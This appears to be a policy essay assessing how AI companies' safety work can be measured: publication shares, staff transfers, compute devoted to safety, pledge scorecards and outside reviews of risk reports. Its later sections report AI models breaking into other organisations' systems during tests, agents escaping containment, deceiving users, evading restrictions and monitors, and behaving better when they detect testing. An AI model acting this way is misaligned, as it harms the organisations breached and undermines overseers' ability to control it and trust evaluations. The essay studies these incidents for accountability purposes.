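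The sample that suggests a striking fall at Anthropic has a serious gap. It left out Anthropic's separate Alignment Science blog, where the company publishes much of its alignment research, including the full report of the cheating experiment. Suppose Harrow puts 20 safety posts and 40 others on its main site, and 20 more safety posts on a specialist blog. Anyone who reads only the main site will conclude that a third of Harrow's output is about safety, when the true proportion is half.

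The three collections also differ in what they include. DeepMind's criteria for indexing a paper differ from OpenAI's for putting a post on the front page of its website, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. DeepMind also publishes much science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share of safety papers but doesn't show that it does less safety research on its most advanced models.

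A perfect sample would still leave the biggest difficulty, which is that companies decide what to publish. They have commercial reasons to keep quiet about methods that make models more capable, and fewer reasons to hide most safety research. Let *s* be the true share of safety in a company's research, *p* the fraction of its safety work that it publishes, and *q* the fraction of its other work that it publishes. The share that outsiders see is then:

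*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Suppose a tenth of Harrow's research is about safety, and Harrow publishes 80% of that research and half of the rest. Safety then makes up 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%, of its published research. If Harrow cuts publication of its other research to 5%, the safety share rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Harrow now looks devoted to safety, although safety is still only a tenth of its research.

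Some safety work should also stay private, such as the details of a safeguard that would help an attacker get past it. A count of published research will therefore underrate a company that does a lot of this work.

Publication counts are better evidence of what a company contributes to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company has published them, and that this was part of the reason for founding Anthropic, of which he is chief executive. An unpublished result does little to help rivals, however many people worked on it. It would be sensible to use the number of safety papers rather than the share, though someone would still have to judge their quality.

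### Staff moved to safety work

Companies that won't say how many safety staff they have will sometimes say how many they are moving. Anthropic did so twice in 2026.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in the same post as the cheating experiment, that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Counting all 150 engineers as safety staff when the post appeared would therefore have included many who were free to return to building products.

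It is also unclear how much of this was safety work. Reliability usually means keeping a service running, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 went to each area. Anthropic admits that the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models in an outside evaluation environment had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

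The later move looks more substantial. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. At the end of November it announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes everyone in this second group as a technical employee.

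Where new safety researchers come from affects the balance between capabilities and safety research. If Harrow has 400 researchers making its models more capable and 100 working on safety, the ratio is four to one. Hiring 100 more safety researchers would bring it down to two to one. Moving 100 across from capabilities would leave 300 and 200, or three to two. Transferring capabilities researchers therefore shifts the balance more than hiring the same number of people or transferring product engineers.

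Moving 100 employees to safety work would add about two percentage points to the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety, whatever the share was before. This assumes that Anthropic has somewhat more than 5,000 employees, as implied by its revenue of $33 billion in nine months and $6.6 million per employee over twelve. The announcement does not establish how large the safety team was beforehand. If it had 119 people, as Glass.ai estimated in March, it would nearly double, from 2.4% to 4.4% of the company. If it had 500, it would grow by a fifth, from 10% to 12%.

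OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not seem to have announced comparable moves with specific numbers. OpenAI did tell the Future of Life Institute that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had moved to the company's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, as Head of AI Resilience. He may do more for safety there than he could have at the company, but a count of the company's staff would not include him.

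Anthropic also has a reason to publicise its transfers. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down, so that those employers will copy the practice. An announcement that a hundred people are moving to safety work would appeal to such recruits. This incentive is no reason to disbelieve the announcement, but the April transfer was temporary, and a journalist could usefully ask in a year how many of the hundred are still working on safety.

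## How much computing power goes to safety

Safety researchers use computing power to train experimental models, test new ones and monitor AI agents, so the staff whom Anthropic moved to safety work will need it too. A large team gets little done if it has to wait for machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given figures for the compute they devote, or have promised to devote, to safety. OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are percentages of different things, so comparing them directly is likely to mislead.

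### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

In OpenAI's pledge, "to date" fixed the total in July 2023, so computing power secured later did not count. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received. "Over the next four years" could mean that OpenAI would keep a fifth of its 2023 machines on alignment until July 2027. It could also mean that OpenAI would take a fifth of what those machines do in, say, one year and spread it over four, which would give alignment an average of only 5% of the 2023 fleet's capacity.

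The team lasted less than a year. When Leike resigned in 2024, he described his team as "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing resources, according to the blogger digidai (2026) in *OpenAI 2024-2025*. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

OpenAI had set no schedule, so it was hard to show at any given date that it had broken the promise. Even if the team received very little in its first ten months, it could in principle have received the rest by 2027. After dissolving the team, OpenAI could also have given the compute to other people working on the same problem, but an outsider would need the company's records to check.

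Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since testified under oath that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This figure deserves more trust than one in a blog post because a witness can face penalties for lying. Outsiders can use it as the total when calculating the share that goes to safety, but the testimony included no figure for safety itself.

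### A fixed promise and a growing fleet

Suppose OpenAI had kept its promise, on the more generous reading, and reserved a fifth of its 2023 fleet for alignment. If the fleet then tripled twice, to nine times its 2023 size, the reserved machines would make up about 2.2% of it (20% ÷ 9).

That is close to what happened. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its fleet had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Epoch AI converts fleets into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million.

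A fifth of the 2023 fleet is about 20,600 H100 equivalents. That would have been 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. On the less generous reading, it would have been about 0.3% by then. (These sums start from December 2023, because that is the earliest total OpenAI gave. The fleet was probably smaller in July, but the compute "secured" may have been larger.)

So OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still been giving about 1% of its compute to the problem two and a half years later. People who remember the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute are remembering a much larger commitment than the company made.

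### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, as Aditya Soni of Reuters reported.

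Unlike OpenAI's pledge, Anthropic's 6% describes what the company had already done. But it is still a self-report and covers only one week, and compute use can vary widely from week to week when a company trains large models. Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, might use 1,000 units of research compute in an ordinary week, 60 of them on safety. If it starts a training run the next week that needs another 1,000 units, safety's share falls from 6% to 3%, even though the safety team still uses 60 units. A company free to choose its sample week could choose a flattering one, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

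Anthropic also has a rule for work that serves two purposes. If a job advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability. For instance, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. The rule is why Anthropic calls its figure conservative, and it can make a big difference. Suppose Harrow's 1,000 units divide like this:

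| Purpose of the work | Units |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 40 |
| Safety and capability equally | 80 |
| Capability only | 880 |

Under Anthropic's rule, Harrow's safety share is 4%. Without any change in how Harrow uses its computing power, the share would be 8% if it counted half of the shared work as safety and 12% if it counted all of it.

The label "conservative" is also accurate only if someone has sorted the work correctly. Most jobs that serve both purposes will serve one more than the other, so someone has to decide which, and a safety researcher and a product manager may well disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard methods for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

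### What does the 12% mean?

Press accounts of Anthropic's post disagree about a second figure, 12%. Soni reports that safety's share rises to 12% for research that AI carries out itself, and Business Today interprets the figure the same way. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12% "depending on the type of research being done", which fits that interpretation. But she describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work.

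EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% differently, as the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to AI-driven research of every kind. On this reading, the figure measures automation and gives no information about safety.

The difference matters. If Soni is right, AI-driven research at Anthropic is unusually heavy on safety. Were a fifth of the research compute AI-driven, for example, safety's share of the other four-fifths would have to be 4.5% to bring the overall figure to 6%:

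0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 6%

If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research uses about an eighth of the research compute, and safety could account for anywhere from none to half of that eighth.

More of the accounts favour Soni's reading, but reporters working quickly from the same sentence can easily make the same mistake. The other reading also has some support, because EconoTimes says that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would naturally want to measure that share. A comparison of companies should use the 6%, whose meaning is much less disputed, and leave out the "up to 12%", especially as a figure for Anthropic's safety share.

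### What OpenAI has said since

In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that "we've shifted a lot of compute", according to the newsletter thezvi. He was explaining why it was a good time to slow down. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5 to 10% of its compute from training to safety.

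Even if Chen's figure is accurate, it doesn't include the share of compute that safety had before the shift. Moving five percentage points to safety could take it from 1% to 6%, or from 15% to 20%. The size of the gain also depends on what the 5 to 10% is a percentage of. If Chen meant training compute rather than all of OpenAI's compute, and training was half of the total, safety gained only 2.5 to 5 percentage points of the total instead of 5 to 10. The shift could also be temporary, because OpenAI's largest frontier training run was on hold when Altman spoke, and pausing a run frees chips only until it resumes.

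OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has required since August adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it. The company extended the monitoring beyond training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

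This 20% is unrelated to the 20% figure from 2023. If the covered work uses 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 20, so monitoring is 20 ÷ 120, or 17% of the combined total. If the covered work is a quarter of the company's research compute, monitoring adds 5 units to every 100, which is 4.8% of the new total.

Some statements about compute give a share without specifying the total. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), people familiar with OpenAI complained that original research had become difficult there. Chen replied that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". But Epoch AI estimates that research of every kind, including model training, took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and running its products took the other half. Foundational research could take a majority of all compute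 only if nearly all of OpenAI's research were foundational, or if research's share of compute had grown sharply by early 2026. Chen more likely meant a majority of research compute, or was counting the training of new models as foundational research. It is unclear which he meant, and he gave no separate figure for safety.

### Why 20% can be less than 6%

| Statement | Figure | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
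| OpenAI's pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Over four years from July 2023 |
| Anthropic's measurement | About 6% | Compute used for AI research | One week in July 2026 |
| Remark attributed to Chen | 5 to 10% moved to safety | Training compute or all compute | Unclear |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% extra | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

The figures in the middle column can't be meaningfully ranked because they measure different things. The pledge is a share of the machines held at a past date, Anthropic's figure is a share of one kind of use in one week, and Chen's figure is a change rather than a share.

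Ranking developers by the percentages they publish can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that Harrow and its rival Pell each have 900 units of compute today. Harrow had 100 units when it promised to give safety 20% of the compute it had secured. It has kept that promise, and its safety researchers still have 20 units, which is now 2.2% of its total. Pell reports that 6% of its research compute goes to safety. It uses 40% of its compute for research, or 360 units, so safety gets 21.6 units, or 2.4% of its total. Pell therefore gives safety slightly more compute than Harrow does, although Harrow's published figure is more than three times as high.

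The 40% is only an illustration. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training in 2025. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, its 6% would be 3.6% of the total. Research's share may well have fallen by then, because Anthropic's customers were using its models far more.

### The totals that outsiders can estimate

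Converting such percentages into numbers of chips requires knowing the size of each developer's fleet. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are a reasonable starting point. The last column shows the 20,600 H100 equivalents from OpenAI's pledge as a share of each company's fleet.

| Developer | Estimated fleet (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | 20,600 as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
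| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.2% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.1% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.3% |

The same number of chips would be nearly three times as large a share of total computing power at xAI as at OpenAI. A smaller company can therefore report a higher safety share than a larger one and still give its safety researchers less computing power.

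The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company published its power capacity. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, then divided the power capacity by what each type of chip draws. It checked this estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. At typical rental prices, that would pay for about 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

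The estimate of Anthropic's total depends partly on a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI may be biased, Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The memo puts Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic grew late in the year or its chips were cheaper. The data centres that Amazon has built for Anthropic are consistent with a total of more than a million H100 equivalents. The campus in Indiana alone held about 470,000 at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google.

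For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to say what the total should include. Google owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. If Google announced that 6% of "our compute" went to safety, that could mean about 95,000 H100 equivalents if "our" meant DeepMind's, or about 300,000 if it meant Google's.

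As a rough estimate, if research took half of Anthropic's fleet, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 25,000 to 52,000 because the fleet's size is uncertain. That is more than the 20,600 OpenAI promised in 2023. But this compares a measurement at one company with an old promise at another, so it does not show that Anthropic does more for safety than OpenAI. It also applies a percentage from July 2026 to a fleet from December 2025, and fleets grow quickly. According to a heading in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

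Outsiders can therefore estimate how much compute a company has, and sometimes how the company divides it between research and products. They can't work out the share that goes to safety from power bills or chip sales, because a chip draws much the same power whether it is testing a safeguard or improving a chatbot, so they depend on the company to disclose it.

### A disclosure that others could compare

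*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. One records how a developer divides its compute among seven uses: evaluation, experiments, running models inside the company, running them for customers, and three successive stages of training.

None of the seven is safety, which cuts across them. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities is doing evaluation, and one that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing post-training. A disclosure about safety would need a second label on each job, with a separate column for work that serves both purposes. Harrow's report for a quarter might look like this, with every figure a percentage of all its compute:

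| Use | All work | Safety only | Safety and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-training | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Post-training | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal use of models | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Running models for customers | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **4** | **5** |

Safety takes between 4 and 9% of all Harrow's compute, depending on how readers count the shared work, or between 5 and 13% if they exclude the compute that serves customers. Readers of this table can use whichever total they prefer, and they can replace Harrow's rule for what counts as safety with another. For example, they could apply Anthropic's rule to both Harrow and Pell.

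Quarterly figures would smooth out the swings caused by most training runs, and a company that reported every quarter could not report only its best week. It would also help if the company kept its categories fixed, or recalculated old figures whenever it changed them. Otherwise the safety share might rise only because the company had relabelled a project.

Such a table should not be very difficult to produce. Chan and colleagues think that developers probably already track their compute closely, to control costs and plan ahead. The main task is sorting it into categories. They suggest software that labels each job when a researcher submits it to the company's computers, and a second program that labels the logs of AI agents. They warn that companies organise research differently, so the same category may cover different work at each. For example, Harrow might record a safety experiment under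 post-training, while Pell might record it under evaluation.

Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. Chan and colleagues rate compute figures as highly sensitive because rivals can use them to learn how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training. Publishing only percentages would hide less than it seems to, since a rival could estimate the amounts by multiplying the percentages by Epoch AI's totals.

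Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would protect companies' secrets and might show whether safety was keeping up overall, but it wouldn't allow comparisons between companies. As a compromise, companies could publish the share of computing power that goes to safety, state what total that share is based on, and disclose the amounts only to a government or an auditor.

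Someone outside the company also needs to check which jobs it counts as safety. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate how much of their research is done by AI, for fear of government intervention. With safety, the temptation is to overstate, and borderline projects make that easy. An assessor could label a random sample of jobs without seeing the company's labels, then report how often the two sets agreed. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could corroborate companies' results or collect the data themselves under a standard procedure. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor measurements like these.

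### Chips and people

Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A researcher might spend a month working out how an AI agent could evade its monitors and use almost no compute, whereas training a large model takes an enormous amount even if few people are involved. A company could therefore give safety 6% of its research compute but a much larger share of its best researchers.

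How much this matters depends on what the company spends on each. Another of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is the share of research spending that goes on compute, with wages and other costs making up the rest. They rate it as less sensitive than a breakdown of compute. Suppose safety gets 6% of Harrow's research compute and 20% of its other research spending. If compute is half of research spending, safety's share of the whole budget is 13%. If compute is 90%, the share is 7.4%:

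0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13%

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%

The more of its research budget a company spends on chips, the less it can cite its staff to explain why safety gets a low share of compute.

Leike's complaint is a reason not to take Anthropic's argument too far. He led a safety team and wanted more compute than he could get, so expertise alone was not enough for at least some safety research. The argument also weakens as AI does more of the research. Business Today reports that by August 2026 Claude could do most of the work, from a high-level prompt and with human oversight, on 26% of the portion of its AI research that Anthropic measured. The figure had been below 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A safety team that wants a thousand of those agents needs the chips to run them, however much expertise it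 has.

However, a higher safety share is not always better. If researchers find a way to run the same safety test with less computing power, the share falls and nothing is lost. The share can also rise because models need more monitoring. OpenAI began using its extra 20% for monitoring because its models had become capable enough, and badly behaved enough, to need it. A company that trained only harmless models would need little monitoring, so it might report a lower safety share than one whose agents kept trying to break out of containment.

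## Checking published commitments against conduct

A company can staff its safety teams well, give them plenty of chips and still not do what it promised in public. Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records, so they have to check its promises mostly against what it publishes.

### The White House pledges

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments include having people attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting model weights, and marking AI-generated images and audio. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks what all sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024.

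The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). The average was about 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

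Two researchers first scored every company separately, and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one. The order of the top few companies is therefore uncertain, but OpenAI clearly did much better than Apple, which got 4 points.

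A company got no point if it had done nothing or if it had acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly. Wang and colleagues consider the test fair because the companies made their commitments in public and say they support transparency.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when a company that had kept the promise would probably have said so. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to publicise the programme to get any reports, but it has good reason not to describe how it watches its own staff for spies. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has each programme. If 95% of companies with a reward programme would publish it, finding nothing published lowers the chance that one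 exists to about 5%. If only 20% of companies with an insider-threat programme would mention it, finding no mention still leaves a 44% chance that one exists.

So the zeros that eight companies got for rewarding outside reports are fairly damning. The zeros that eleven companies got for protecting model weights are less so. (The study gives the average score for protecting weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

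A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Press reports of a broken promise also could not lower a company's score, because the researchers used only what companies had published themselves.

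Many companies also received full credit for marking images and sound because they don't produce any. If four of a company's 11 points came this way, excluding the indicators that didn't apply to it would lower its score from 37% (11 of 30) to 27% (7 of 26).

Even when a company deserves a point, the point doesn't show that the commitments changed its conduct. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but most companies would do that anyway to sell their products. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory with weaker models could have argued that they did not yet apply to it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after a pledge, what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

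### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined how often nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish safety results for the models they release. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a result for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1%) had a result available by launch.

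A result counted only if it was a specific finding about a named model, such as how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. A statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek publishes an account of its safety tests and risk management, but readers can't match that account to the results of a particular release.

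The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results toward its other sizes, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published thorough results only for the largest would score 10%, while a company that released a single model with equally thorough results would score 100%. The 857 releases include 116 research models and 741 meant for products. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the nine companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

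The 3.6% can't be compared with an American figure, because SemiAnalysis didn't give one. American developers publish system cards for some of their major launches, but those cards alone aren't enough to calculate it. A fair count would have to include every small and experimental model that Google, Meta and others have released since 2021, and many of those may also lack a safety result.

SemiAnalysis also found, without relying on counts of small versions, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. By contrast, OpenAI's system cards report tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.

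Chinese regulators may have seen test results that the public has not. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, with penalties that include fines and loss of a licence. But according to SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Indian Express, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A company could therefore satisfy its regulator without testing whether its model would help somebody make a weapon. Either way, the lack of a published result doesn't prove that a company ran no test.

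### What companies answer when asked

The Future of Life Institute asked the companies some of these questions in the survey for its Summer 2026 index. Five companies answered.

| Company | How far has it carried out its framework? | Did it commission outside tests before release? | Did it release the version it had tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In progress | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Substantially | Yes | Yes |
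| Google DeepMind | Fully | Yes | No, it made "very minor" changes |
| Meta | Substantially | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | It has no framework | No | Yes |

OpenAI's last answer is unclear because the published survey repeats Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column, down to the name of Google's model.

Google DeepMind answered most confidently about its framework and OpenAI most modestly, although both SaferAI and the institute's reviewers rated OpenAI's framework higher. Google DeepMind may have less to carry out because its framework leaves more to its discretion, or OpenAI may have judged itself more strictly. In either case, a ranking based on these answers would reward companies for promising little or for judging themselves generously.

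The survey asked companies that chose "substantially" to list the parts they had not yet put in place and say when they would. The institute published no such list from Anthropic or Meta. With one, outsiders could have checked a year later whether those parts were in place.

In its answer about versions, Google DeepMind chose the option saying that its documentation describes every change made after testing, but then explained that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention the changes. It pointed to its fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship model under its framework. The changes may well have been trivial, but because the company decides which models count as new, it also decides when it owes the public a full report.

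The institute also asked whether outside tests came before or after broad internal use, when many teams in the company can already use the model. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished afterwards. One other company answered "before", although the index's text describes OpenAI as the only company to have disclosed the order. The reviewers sensibly recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins, though OpenAI drew this criticism by answering a question that most of its rivals left blank.

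The "yes" answers on outside tests cover quite different arrangements. OpenAI named government institutes in the United States and Britain and several private testers, and gave some of them a version of the model without its usual refusals. Anthropic named only the British institute, for cyber risks, and referred readers to its system cards for the rest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both keep the final say over what their cards report about outside tests. Google DeepMind also pays its testers, but says the payment never depends on their conclusions.

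### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

A few outsiders have had access to more than published documents. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

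METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Grading the published report could not have revealed these miscommunications.

METR later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development.

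METR doubts Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. PulseAugur, whose summaries are machine-written and therefore weak evidence, lists two disagreements over the Opus 4.6 report. The first is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the tests less informative. The second is that it may misbehave without being detected.

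METR can accept the conclusion without accepting the argument because it has its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task each Claude model can complete. But Anthropic will use its methods again on more capable models, and METR may not be able to vouch independently for those later conclusions. If the argument has gaps now, readers have less reason to trust the word "low" in a later report.

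In response, Anthropic answered questions and revised the Opus 4.6 report, and METR reviewed both versions. METR also wrote two reviews of the section on automated research. The second took account of planned changes, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. METR recommends that readers use the first review, which judges the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

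METR's review comes closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than a scorecard does, because METR could ask questions and Anthropic had to justify itself to METR. But METR published its review of the February report in May, so it could not have affected any decision Anthropic made in between.

Anthropic's policy also rarely requires such a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 risk report. He would request one next time. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, which he thought was a long gap given how fast the field now moves.

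For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. METR tested internal models and read non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). METR also states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Each company received its own private report, so outsiders cannot compare the four.

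### Incidents at the four highest-graded companies

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

| Company | Disclosed | Whose systems | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
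| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Meta reported a misconfigured test run by Irregular, a security firm |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* had made an inquiry |

These four companies also had the highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence from before any of the disclosures. If the incidents were unrelated to the grades, the chance that they would involve exactly the top four of the nine companies would be 1 in 126. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are at least two other explanations.

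The companies' published commitments did not bind them. OpenAI had told the institute in its survey answers that internal use of models becomes a risk in itself as they get better at cyberattacks, and that it was accelerating its work on safeguards. Although OpenAI had evidently understood the danger, its models broke into Hugging Face within weeks.

The commitments may also have covered the wrong stage. Frameworks mostly set out what a company must do before it deploys a model, but these incidents happened during tests. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needs the flexibility. If the frameworks hardly covered tests, a company could have had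 such an incident without breaking any promise, and a high grade for its framework would be weak evidence that it ran its tests safely.

The other explanation is that these companies look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through its own records, and a company that never does this will have nothing to report. A company that runs no demanding cyber tests also can't have an incident during one. Meta's incident happened in a test run by Irregular, which both Meta and OpenAI had named in the survey as an outside tester. Using such testers improves a company's grade but also gives its models more opportunities to get out of the test environment.

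The five lower-graded companies may have had unreported incidents. The Future of Life Institute records one incident at Alibaba Cloud, where an AI agent acted without permission, although reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. Reuters has reported that Chinese AI agents deceived users and evaded restrictions in tests.

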